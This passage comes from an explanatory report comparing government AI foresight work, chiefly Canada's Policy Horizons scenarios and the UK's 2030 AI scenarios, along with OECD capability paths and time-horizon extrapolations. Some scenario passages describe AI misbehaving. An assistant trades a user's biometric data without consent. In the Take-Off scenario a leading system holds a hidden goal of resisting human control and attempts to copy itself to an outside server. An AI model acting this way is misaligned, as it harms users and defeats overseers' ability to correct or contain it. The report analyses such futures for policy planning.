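The other nine cover security, trust in AI, bias, the prediction of human behaviour, small models that run on phones, smart environments, privacy, data about children, and relationships. None of the ten is about AI that surpasses humans. The security insight comes closest, since it describes how groups outside government could gain abilities that only states have had. But the danger it describes comes from people who use AI as a tool, and the staff do not consider what happens if AI becomes more capable than its users.

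The same insight also shows how quickly this kind of work ages. It describes GPT-4 Turbo as the model "currently considered the most powerful", but OpenAI released that model in November 2023 and had launched stronger ones well before February 2025. Some delay is normal when several departments have to review a text. However, if a study of the future starts from information more than a year old, some of the possible future developments it describes will already have happened by the time anyone reads it.

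Some of the second ten insights cover what AI itself might be able to do. Policy Horizons Canada (2025) considered AI that reasons better, and warned that its remaining errors could become harder to detect. Such a system might also argue validly from a false premise. Policy Horizons Canada's *AI could accelerate the development and deployment of robots* (2025) covered robots that work outside controlled settings such as car factories.

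Policy Horizons Canada's *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025) described a possible future general-purpose agent that carries out multi-step tasks at any hour. It contrasted this with the assistants of the time, Siri and Alexa, which people mostly asked about the weather and local businesses. Agents that do much of what the paper described are now ordinary products.

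### Canada's four scenarios

In February 2026 Policy Horizons Canada combined all twenty insights into *Scenarios for an AI-enabled World*, the next report in its *Foresight on AI* series. The report has no stated time horizon, but its dated vignettes are set in 2035. Much of it is comics, invented letters and mock screens, meant to help officials picture each future.

In "AI everywhere all at once", AI is part of nearly every public space, home and workplace, and many people have accepted the end of privacy. A parent learns from a school dashboard that her son fidgets 32.7% more than his classmates. In "Wired for connection", people rely on AI agents for advice, friendship and sometimes love. One newlywed tells her wife that she has been with an AI called Ava for three years, and the three of them end up with a relationship contract.

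"Algorithms in the shadows" is about unreliable AI that institutions have adopted too quickly. In it, an insurer writes to a customer in January 2035 to refund $8,634.74 because a faulty system overcharged him. A park puts up a sign warning visitors not to trust AI advice about bears. In "Automation's ripples and riptides", AI transforms work without fully automating most jobs. Some companies dismiss staff, then ask them to come back when the new system doesn't work. A botched software update shuts down more than a million robots worldwide.

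None of the four scenarios includes AI that surpasses humans in general, but a few vignettes show small versions of problems that worry AI safety researchers. In one, a father asks his phone to order a pizza and find a coupon, and the assistant trades his biometric data for the coupon. In another, a student complains about a friend who posts too much, and her phone blocks the friend to protect her mental health. In both cases the AI pursues a goal in a way that its user never wanted. The harm is small because the AI can't do much, and none of the scenarios shows what would happen if a much more capable system had the same flaw.

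The scenarios also differ little in how good AI becomes, although the staff could have treated this as a critical uncertainty. In the fourth, AI raises productivity but needs tedious human checking. The staff point out that if a person must review everything a model produces, the model is in practice only as fast as its reviewers. That is true as long as the review is necessary. If AI became more reliable than the people checking it, employers would have a reason to stop checking, and both the bottleneck and the reviewers' jobs would disappear.

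Another weakness is that the four futures could all happen at once. In the same year, a country's people could lose their privacy, befriend chatbots, suffer from unreliable algorithms and see their workplaces reorganised. The scenarios are therefore less useful for stress-testing a policy, and work better as a list of problems that a department might otherwise miss.

The four scenarios are still useful because many effects of adopting AI would arrive even if it stopped improving tomorrow, and Canadian governments have more control over schools, insurers and landlords than over the pace of research at foreign companies. But an official who read only these scenarios would not learn that many AI researchers take the possibility of much more capable systems seriously.

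### The Ottawa workshop

Another part of the Canadian government, the Privy Council Office, had discussed such systems nearly a year earlier. On 26 March 2025, it hosted a full-day meeting in Ottawa on what the next generations of AI could mean for national security, together with the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

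*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and da Mota, is CIGI's summary of the discussions, published in 2026. Cass-Beggs runs the initiative and previously headed strategic foresight at the OECD. The scenarios look to 2030 and include AI far beyond human level, both with and without reliable human control. Participants received a background paper with the scenarios beforehand, discussed them in groups on the day, and could later comment on a draft of the summary.

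The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This probably helped intelligence officials speak freely about unlikely or alarming futures, but it also means that readers cannot tell which ideas came from the government. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations. The Privy Council Office evidently thought the subject deserved a day of senior people's time, but that does not mean the Canadian government accepts any of the conclusions.

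Staff from Policy Horizons led two of the discussion groups, so the unit knew about scenarios involving superhuman AI eleven months before it published four scenarios that left it out. The two projects may have divided the work, with one covering security and the other covering daily life. Even so, the most extreme possibilities that Canadian officials have discussed can be read only in a think tank's report.

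### Foresight capacity in other countries

If few governments study where AI could lead, one possible reason is that few have anyone who could do it. A rough check is to compare the number that do with ratings of foresight capacity. In 2024, the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI) project rated 30 countries on whether the central government can foster strategic foresight and "anticipatory innovation", which roughly means trying out new policies before problems make them necessary. The average score was about 6.2 out of 10.

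Denmark and Finland had the highest rating, 9. Estonia, New Zealand, Sweden and the UK had 8, and Canada, Lithuania, Norway, Spain and the United States had 7. Hungary, Italy and Poland had the lowest, 4. The table shows these ratings beside the AI count for the two national governments in it and the thirteen jurisdictions still open.

| Jurisdiction | SGI rating, 2024 | Relevant body or practice | AI study that meets the criteria |
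|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 9 | Foresight unit in the Prime Minister's Office | Not checked, apart from the general report to 2045 |
| UK | 8 | Government Office for Science | Yes |
| New Zealand | 8 | Long-term briefings that the law requires | Not checked |
| Canada | 7 | Policy Horizons Canada | Yes |
| United States | 7 | Many agencies, no central coordinator | Not checked |
| France | 6 | France Stratégie | Not checked |
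| Germany | 6 | Research ministry's foresight programme | Not checked |
| Netherlands | 6 | Advisory councils and planning institutes | Possibly, in 2021 |
| Australia | 6 | New initiatives, older defence work | Not checked |
| Japan | 5 | Ministries rarely plan for several scenarios | Not checked |
| Singapore | Not rated | Centre for Strategic Futures | Not checked |
| EU institutions | Not rated | Several foresight units | Not checked |
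| South Korea, China, United Arab Emirates | Not rated | Not assessed | Not checked |

Britain and Canada are rated above average but not at the top, so a reader could not have identified them from the ratings alone. Finland is rated higher but did not make AI the subject of its main foresight report. The comparison cannot yet show which other countries have foresight capacity but have chosen not to use it on AI.

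The ratings are also a doubtful guide. Denmark's 9 is based largely on ten-year plans for the public finances, which take skill but have little to do with imagining new technologies. Sweden's entry mostly covers research funding and digital government, and mentions that the country's committee on technological innovation and ethics closed in 2022. Finland also has a 9, yet SGI describes its planning as rigid, preferring single trajectories to several possible futures.

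SGI's assessors found little foresight in Canada and wrote that the government more or less cancelled Policy Horizons in the mid-2000s, although the unit published studies throughout the 2010s and a brief on generative AI in 2023. Canada still received a 7, which in SGI's wording means that the government can foster foresight "most of the time". The rating fits the assessors' explanation so poorly that it should not carry much weight.

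The descriptions behind the ratings are more useful, because they suggest where to look for other AI studies. New Zealand is one good place. Its Public Service Act 2020 requires departments to publish a long-term insights briefing on future trends, risks and opportunities at least once every three years. Departments do this independently of ministers, so one could write about advanced AI without a minister's request.

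Germany's research ministry ran a scanning programme from 2019 to mid-2022 that identified or updated 50 to 60 topics every six months, and a panel of experts chose some for deeper study. AI was very likely among the topics, but listing a topic is not the same as writing scenarios about it. France Stratégie has a mandate to write scenarios for the prime minister. Spain, which is not among the thirteen, has a foresight office that reports directly to its prime minister.

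The Netherlands has no central foresight unit, but its public research institutes produced what SGI calls "an avalanche of futures studies" in 2022 and 2023, using standard scenario methods. A search for government foresight that looked only for central units would miss these studies.

There is little public evidence that Singapore has studied where AI could lead. The theme of the Centre for Strategic Futures' 2026 Futures Conversation is *K-shaped world*, a phrase economists use when some groups gain while others fall behind. AI could easily be part of that discussion, but the theme doesn't show whether the centre has written AI scenarios.

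### Foresight inside national AI strategies

National AI strategies, which set out governments' plans for research, skills, regulation and so on, provide the best evidence against the claim that few governments study where AI could lead. More than 60 countries had published one by 2025. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) found eight foresight methods in a sample of these strategies.

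| Method | Share of strategies |
|---|---|
| Expert panels | 80% |
| Horizon scanning | 65% |
| Scenarios | 55% |
| Technology roadmapping | 45% |
| Trend extrapolation | 40% |
| Participatory workshops | 35% |
| Delphi surveys | 25% |
| Cross-impact analysis | 20% |

Cross-impact analysis estimates how one event would change the chances of others. The average strategy used between three and four of these methods. Azin and Zandhessami say their sample has "15–20" strategies, but they list 20, and the percentages fit 20 exactly, which means eleven strategies used scenarios. The sample includes eleven of the jurisdictions not yet settled in the count, all except New Zealand and the EU institutions. Even if all nine other countries in the sample used scenarios, at least two of these eleven jurisdictions must have used them too.

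These results may overstate how much foresight governments did, because the bar for counting it was low. Two researchers coded each document and counted implicit as well as explicit use, so a strategy could qualify without naming a method. A government that asked a committee of professors for advice could plausibly get credit for an expert panel, and a few paragraphs about how AI might develop could pass as a scenario. The coders applied this loose definition fairly consistently (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

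Azin and Zandhessami sorted the strategies' goals into twelve categories. Economic competitiveness appeared in 95% of the documents, scientific leadership in 90% and national security in 45%. No category covers preparation for AI much more capable than today's. Expert panels tended to appear alongside goals for scientific leadership, and roadmaps alongside funding. So governments probably used foresight mainly to decide which research to fund, on the assumption that the country wanted more AI sooner.

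The documents are also old. The study's stated range is 2017 to 2025, but the newest strategy it lists dates from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched. Governments may have become more interested in advanced AI since then, and the sample would not show it. The study is good evidence that governments know how to use foresight methods on AI, but weak evidence that they have used them to ask how far the technology could go.

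### Secret and unpublished work

Governments may also have studied advanced AI without publishing the results. Britain's internal register of AI risks is one sign of this. Another is that intelligence officials took part in the Ottawa workshop, and only a summary of it is public. In Australia, according to SGI, defence and intelligence agencies valued foresight long before the rest of the government took an interest.

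Secrecy probably hides more government work on AI's capabilities than on its adoption. Governments have little reason to keep a study of how chatbots affect schools secret, but they have good reason to hide one on how an enemy might use superhuman hacking systems. A count of published work could therefore make governments look more focused on everyday effects than they are, though nobody outside the agencies doing the secret work can say by how much.

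Secrecy limits how useful even excellent scenarios can be. A health or education ministry cannot plan around scenarios its staff are not allowed to read, and outside experts cannot point out a path the scenarios missed. Public scenarios also let a parliament ask what the government would do in each one.

### Testing today's models

Some governments have set up AI security institutes, whose staff know the technology far better than most foresight offices do. But these institutes test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities rather than study where AI could lead.

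Suppose an institute gives a new model 100 hacking tasks and the model completes 60. That result measures an existing system, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A scenario team would ask what the country should do if, in 2032, anyone with a laptop can run a model that completes all 100. No one can answer that by testing, because the model doesn't exist yet and the answer depends on laws, rivals and how quickly companies fix their software.

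Test results are still some of the best starting points for scenarios. Suppose a model's time horizon is eight hours and has been doubling every six months. If that continued for two years, it would double four times and reach 128 hours, or a little over three working weeks. This is a forecast that people could check later. A foresight team would start from it, add one scenario in which the trend stalls and another in which it speeds up, and work out what each would mean for taxes, policing or defence.

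New tests can also show that a scenario is out of date. If the team had written a scenario in which progress stops in 2026, and the next three models each doubled the previous time horizon, it should drop that scenario or change its starting date. An institute could do both testing and scenario work if a government asked it to, but the scenario work would also need people who understand ministries, budgets and public opinion, who are not usually the people who design hacking tests.

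## How did the United Kingdom build its AI scenarios for 2030?

The UK's Government Office for Science first built its AI scenarios in 2023. It chose a few critical uncertainties, combined the extreme outcomes of each, threw out the combinations that made little sense, and asked experts to vote on the rest. It revised the scenarios in June 2026.

### Five uncertainties

Officials built the first set of scenarios quickly so that it could inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government helped. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team began with 27 uncertainties, such as how much companies would invest in each model, whether researchers could understand a model's inner workings, and how much global conflict there would be. If each had only two possible outcomes, there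 would be about 134 million possible futures, so the team grouped them into five critical uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each.

| Uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI responds to requests under human oversight | Early AGI sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | Large companies control most AI; chips and data are scarce | Many start-ups and open-source developers; chips and data are plentiful |
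| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI | AI runs some critical systems although safety measures lag behind |
| Use | Few attractive products and a wary public | AI is part of many daily routines and the public approves |
| Global cooperation | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources; conflict disrupts supply chains |

(The office uses AGI to mean a system that performs at human level or higher across most cognitive tasks.)

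Grouping made the problem manageable, but each row now combines several questions. For example, "open access" means both many developers and plentiful chips, although a country could easily have one without the other. Officials admitted that the two-way split was "unrealistically binary" and added detail back when they wrote the full scenarios.

They also treated some developments as close to certain and assumed them in every scenario. Frontier models would keep improving for a few years, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more online services would rely on machine learning.

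### Removing combinations that make no sense

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To reduce them, the team used morphological analysis, the method behind Finland's futures table. Analysts judge whether each pair of outcomes could plausibly occur together. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so the analysts have 40 judgements to make.

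Suppose, as an invented example, that they rule out low capability together with high use. They might argue that if AI can only respond to requests, with a person overseeing it, most people won't build it into their daily routines. Access, safety and cooperation can each still go either way, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations contain this pair. Removing them leaves 24.

Suppose they then rule out low capability together with open access. Eight of the original combinations contain that pair too, but the first decision already removed the four with high use. The second removes the other four, leaving 20.

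The British team narrowed the combinations to 13. Its description of the method does not list the pairs of outcomes it ruled out, but if the team eliminated combinations only by excluding pairs, it must have excluded at least four. No three exclusions leave exactly 13 combinations, but four can, for example if each excluded pair shares one outcome with the next in a chain.

The method saves no work on a problem this small, since it takes 40 judgements to check 32 combinations. It becomes useful for larger problems, such as six uncertainties with five levels each, which produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of levels to check.

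The results are only as good as the judgements about which combinations to rule out, and a single judgement can remove a quarter of all the futures. In 2023 an analyst could reasonably have ruled out unsafe AI combined with high use, by reasoning that people avoid products that harm them. That would have excluded a future close to Take-Off, the most dangerous of the 2026 scenarios, in which countries and companies rush to adopt an unsafe system because they fear falling behind.

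The team also kept at least one pair that looks contradictory. A 2023 scenario called "Unpredictable Advanced AI" combines the most open access possible with the least global cooperation. By the definitions in the table, this means chips are plentiful while conflict is disrupting their supply. The story, in which someone releases highly capable open-source models in a hostile world, is plausible. The apparent contradiction comes from putting ownership and chip supply under one heading.

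Checking outcomes in pairs also misses contradictions that only appear when three are combined. For example, a scenario might have AI that can do most office work, employers who use it everywhere, and few job losses. Any two of these can go together, but all three need an explanation. One of the 2026 scenarios, Augmented Growth, comes close to combining them, so it includes an explanation of why employers would keep their staff.

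Experts then voted on the 13 remaining combinations, and the team kept five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. Because the experts were not voting on likelihood, a feature that appears in four of the five scenarios isn't necessarily 80% likely.

The office also hired a research company, Thinks, to find out what members of the public thought of the five scenarios. Participants cared more about safety than about how capable AI became, and found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. Officials acknowledged that this exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been.

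### What changed in 2026

By the time the government published the first report, parts of it were out of date, as its authors had warned might happen.

For the update, the Government Office for Science formed a team with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. Thirteen government bodies contributed to the workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. Sixteen outside experts reviewed drafts or gave advice, among them Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge. None of the sixteen is listed as representing a trade union, although AI's effect on jobs is one of the main subjects.

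The team reviewed the five uncertainties and decided that they still covered the main questions. Its largest change was to add a sixth, labour displacement, meaning the extent to which AI replaces workers. The original uncertainty about AI use had combined how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. Two hospitals could give every clerk the same AI system, for example, but one might keep its clerks and see more patients while the other dismisses half of them. Adoption would be equally high in both, but displacement would be much higher in the second.

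The team also moved limits on chips and data from the "access" heading to "capability", which happens to remove the contradiction described above. It moved misuse by criminals and hostile states from "use" to "safety", which it renamed "security". A low security score can now mean that AI disobeys its operators, that criminals use it effectively, or both, although these problems call for different policies.

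Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of the scale are the most extreme outcomes that the team considered plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than that of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. A 5 for security allows for some malicious use. Adding up the scores makes no sense, because a high score is good on security but usually bad on displacement.

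| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation | Closest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
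| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

These scores come from the section headings of the Government Office for Science update. Its chart descriptions sometimes give different scores. For Slow Burn, the description gives security as about 5 and labour displacement as just above 0, which is outside the scale, and an annex gives access as 2. The differences are small, and the scores are rough judgements.

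Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations and 60 pairs of outcomes to check. The office says it used the same method as before, but it gives no new count of combinations. Four of the five scenarios are also based on earlier ones, so the team probably revised the old set more than it searched for a new one.

### The five worlds

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current designs. AI writes nearly all code, but people are still better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended work, and many organisations give AI little freedom to act alone. It adds little to economic growth and replaces mostly junior jobs.

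Progress also slows in Open Frontier, this time because international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and Chinese systems become the usual choice outside the United States and Europe. Attackers generally stay ahead of defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of an AI system.

Augmented Growth is the most hopeful of the five scenarios. By 2030 AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but laws, social preferences and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. Allied countries have agreed on safety standards because of serious accidents and attacks, though they struggle to check compliance.

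AI is equally capable in the Transformation Economy scenario, but two American companies control the leading systems and employers use them to replace staff. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI research becomes largely automated, and from 2029 the best systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. During training, the leading system acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control, and it now runs critical systems. The economy grows quickly, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

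For most departments, the most useful comparison is between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The two have the same score for capability, but one leads to a boom and the other to mass unemployment. The scenarios therefore assume that what happens to Britain depends a lot on how employers use AI and who owns it. They are not evidence that employers would behave in either way, because the team chose the scores and then wrote stories to fit them.

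The updated set also no longer includes a world in which anyone can download AI that outperforms experts, or one in which AI that powerful does what its operators want. In 2023, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for both capability and access, and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The team merged the two into Take-Off, which scores 2 for access and 1 for security.

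The first gap matters because the office estimates that open-weight models are only about three months behind closed ones of similar ability. The second makes results harder to interpret, because if a policy fails in Take-Off, officials can't easily tell whether it failed because AI was so capable or because AI didn't follow instructions.

A department that watches only AI's capabilities may also have little time left to prepare by the time it learns which world it is heading for. In both of the slower worlds, progress slows only after 2028, and in Transformation Economy and Take-Off the big advances arrive in 2029.

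### No probabilities and no British policy

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for the five scenarios because it treats the future of AI as deeply uncertain. Leaving out probabilities also keeps departments from preparing only for the most likely scenario.

The scenario report still contains some judgements of likelihood. One of its key findings is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating frontier AI towards 2030. This suggests that Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is considered less likely in that respect. The report also describes the middle level of capability as a continuation of current trends, which many readers will take to be the default. Giving rough probabilities, with a warning about how uncertain they were, might have been more useful than leaving readers to infer them.

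The scenarios also leave out any new policy by the British government. Officials could not use a scenario to test whether a national retraining scheme would help if the scenario already included one. In 2023 the team also excluded any largely favourable future, because most of the experts it consulted thought that a good outcome would require government action. The scenarios therefore describe what might happen if Britain did nothing new for years, an assumption that the Government Office for Science itself called implausible.

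Augmented Growth, which the team added in 2026 to give a more balanced picture, doesn't quite follow this rule. Its safety standards come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that Britain belongs to, so the British government would have had to agree to them. Public services also improve greatly, which seems unlikely without decisions by the government that runs them. A department that tests a plan against this scenario partly assumes that other departments have already succeeded.

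Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wants the scenarios to be a shared baseline for the whole government. Suppose the Treasury expects AI to replace a tenth of office workers while the education department plans for AI that replaces almost nobody. Each plan could be sensible on its own, but the two would conflict. With common scenarios, officials can at least compare their plans under the same conditions. But if every department uses the same five scenarios, none will plan for a future that the set leaves out, just as none planned before 2020 for a pandemic that resembled neither influenza nor SARS.

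### Limits that the office acknowledges

The 2023 team warned that it might have missed evidence or perspectives because it worked fast, and that its scenarios would not suit every policy question. The 2026 update lists more limits. Its six uncertainties cover technology and politics but none is directly about society, so a department interested in loneliness, inequality or the quality of jobs has to develop those subjects itself. A lack of energy, data or computing power could also hold back AI more than the scenarios suggest.

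The scenarios' most important limitation is probably the assumption that more capable AI leads to more adoption. Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The Government Office for Science accepts that laws, costs or mistrust could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs, but none of the five scenarios shows this. That is a serious omission for a government, since public bodies can be slow to adopt technology that works well elsewhere.

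The office also warns against relying too much on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures them mainly on software work and similar tasks, where a computer can check the answer, so they may not apply to messier jobs.

The update also gives two different rates of progress. In its introduction, the time horizon rises from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. An annex, which relies on research from 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months. After two more years at the slower rate, AI could complete tasks that take a person about 130 hours, or three working weeks. At the faster rate, it could complete tasks of about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of work. A reader could argue from the slower rate that the middle level of capability is ambitious, or from the faster rate that it is too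 cautious.

### Who works out what the government needs?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the 2026 scenarios explore possible futures but do not focus on what the government would need to be able to do in them. The Take-Off scenario, for example, includes a leaked memo suggesting that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but does not cover how Britain would respond.

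The update was in one respect less practical than the report it replaced. In 2023, officials named three measures that would probably help in any scenario: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and working more closely with other countries. They also set out choices ministers would have to make, such as whether the benefits of open-source AI justify the risks. The 2026 key findings contain no such list, and the office presents them as help with interpretation rather than policy advice.

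The Government Office for Science kept its 2030 AI scenarios broad so that every department could use them, and it expects each department to work out what they would mean for its own area. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), officials are supposed to ask what would become easier or harder for their team in each scenario, what they could measure to see which one was approaching, and where their plans would fail. The office also offers to help them.

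This division of work makes sense for many subjects. The health department knows more about hospitals than foresight specialists do, and a central list of everything the government might need would be long and probably wrong in places. Mengesha and colleagues accept that exploring possible worlds may be a necessary first step. They also checked their own collection of AI crises against the five worlds. In a first assessment, every crisis could happen in at least two of the worlds, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

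The answer is less convincing for emergencies that involve several departments. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the response might need technical experts, the police, cloud computing companies and foreign governments. Each department could study its own part carefully and assume that another was in charge. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the government has not named anyone to work out which abilities it needs across departments, and better scenarios would not fix that.

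### How departments have used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which made the scenarios, says departments across the government have used them and still ask for them regularly, but it names only one department as an example. There may well be many more uses, since officials often test policies before ministers announce them and have little reason to publish the results.

The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, adapted the framework to study how AI could affect health and care. Its staff assumed that highly capable AI would exist, reasoning that the important question for them was now how the health system would use, govern and benefit from it.

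They then redefined several of the other uncertainties. Access came to mean whether the health system had the infrastructure to use AI on a large scale, and whom it would then depend on. Adoption now included the risk of being locked in to one supplier. Global cooperation became partly about whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it.

The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended all three further into the future to see how the system would cope with more extreme conditions. For each, staff compared the effects on health services, social care, patients, the workforce and equity. They also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check that the scenarios were credible and to find missed risks. They removed the names from the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme, and used them to improve the scenarios.

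This work shows that a department can adapt the general scenarios to its own field. The decision to leave out Slow Burn and Open Frontier is harder to defend. If a ministry trains fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans, its biggest risk is that AI improves slowly or hospitals don't trust it. The three scenarios the department kept all score at least 3 for capability and 4 for adoption, so the department cannot use them to test for that mistake. The published account describes the method in some detail but does not mention any health policy that changed as a result.

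## What other methods are used to map where AI could lead?

The British office mapped AI's future by combining uncertainties. Other researchers score how capable AI might become, extend measured trends, write stories with dates in them, poll experts, or have officials act out a crisis. The results can differ a lot even for the same year, mainly because each method starts from different assumptions.

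| Method | What it takes as given | What it produces | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability paths | A scale of abilities and a few speeds of progress | A profile of AI's abilities in a chosen year | The scores look like measurements but are guesses |
| Trend extrapolation | The trend will continue | A date or a number | The trend bends, or the measure stops working |
| Combined uncertainties | Which few factors matter most | A grid of possible worlds | The authors leave out a combination that matters |
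| Dated story | One chain of events | An account that readers can check as time passes | Readers mistake one path for the likely one |
| Expert survey | People who build AI can predict it | A spread of dates or probabilities | A change of wording moves the answer by decades |
| Forecasting tournament or market | Skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones | Probabilities, which markets can update quickly | Nobody can score a long-range forecast for years |
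| Tabletop exercise | A crisis and its starting facts | Decisions, and the gaps they expose | The starting facts largely determine the decisions |

### Four paths on nine scales

The OECD study of AI trajectories, by Hobbs and colleagues, focuses on how capable AI could be in 2030. Its four paths are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The study contains little about who will own the systems or what will happen to jobs, which the British scenarios cover at length.

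For each path, the team gave AI a score from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. The scale comes from an earlier OECD project in which AI researchers and psychologists compared AI with people. These are the scores for the two middle paths:

| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress Slows, 2030 | Progress Continues, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
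| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Metacognition (checking its own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the Progress Stalls scenario, every score stays at its late-2024 level. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI scores 5 on every ability except the last two, where it scores 4.

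The five-point scale hides large differences between paths. The two middle ones, Progress Slows and Progress Continues, never differ by more than one point, but their written descriptions are very different. In Progress Slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, and someone still has to set up the task and review important decisions. In Progress Continues, AI carries out month-long professional projects from general directions. The scale also misses recent progress. The study uses information up to October 2025, but Progress Stalls keeps the scores from late 2024.

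AI improves unevenly, so each path also has two variants. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, systems are creative and check their own reasoning well, but they struggle to retain anything they learn after training. A hospital could use such a system to read scans but might have to explain its procedures again every morning. In Digital-Only AI, robots stay at their 2024 level while AI gets much better at office work.

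The team pairs each path with a precedent. Airliners got faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020. Technologies have evidently followed all four paths before, but that isn't evidence of which one AI will follow.

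Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the paths. The nine AI and robotics specialists they interviewed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had little confidence in their own predictions for 2030. Some thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most or all mental work, was plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even in several decades. The team concluded that the evidence could not rule out any path and that accurate probabilities would be hard to give.

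But experts might say they "cannot rule out" a path whether they give it a 3% chance or a 60% chance. When interviewers asked what they expected in 2030, the experts described levels of performance that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. They evidently thought these middle paths were likelier than the extremes, which a planner would miss if told only that all four are plausible.

### Extending a measured trend

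The OECD study supports its paths with a calculation based on time horizons. If a horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it equals the starting horizon multiplied by 2^(t/d). For software work, the starting horizon was 137 minutes at a 50% success rate, and METR's data at the time showed a doubling every seven months. (The text also gives 217 minutes for GPT-5. Since 137 minutes is 2 hours and 17 minutes, someone probably misread 2:17.)

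Progress Continues assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. That gives eight doublings in the 56 months from October 2025 to mid-2030, so the horizon grows 256-fold, to about 35,000 minutes, or 585 hours. The study reports this as 24 days, which is correct only if people work 24 hours a day. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so the task would take that person about three and a half months. The path's written description has AI doing projects that take a person "roughly a month", which is much shorter than the calculation implies.

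In Progress Slows, each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% longer than the one before. In Progress Accelerates, each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the next takes 6.3, then 5.67, and the infinite series adds up to only 70 months. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite time horizon by August 2031. If each doubling took 30% less time, the series would add up to 23 months, and the date would be September 2027. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% is fairly arbitrary, and they stop extrapolating at a time horizon of one month because they think the measure is no longer useful beyond that.

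Newer data point to much earlier dates. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Even the Progress Accelerates scenario has a shorter time horizon than 27 hours for November 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long, or about 2.6 doublings away.

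| Length of task | Doublings from 27 hours | Time at 3.6 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months | 18 months |
| 730 hours (the OECD's month) | 4.8 | 17 months | 33 months |

AI could succeed at a month's work about half the time by autumn 2027 at the newer rate, or by late spring 2028 at the older one.

Many jobs require a success rate above 50%. In the OECD's data, GPT-5 could complete 137-minute tasks half the time but only 26-minute tasks 80% of the time, a gap of about 2.4 doublings. If the gap is the same for today's models, they would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks about nine months after reaching 50%, even with the faster doubling. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so dividing it by the older 137 minutes would not give a reliable growth rate.

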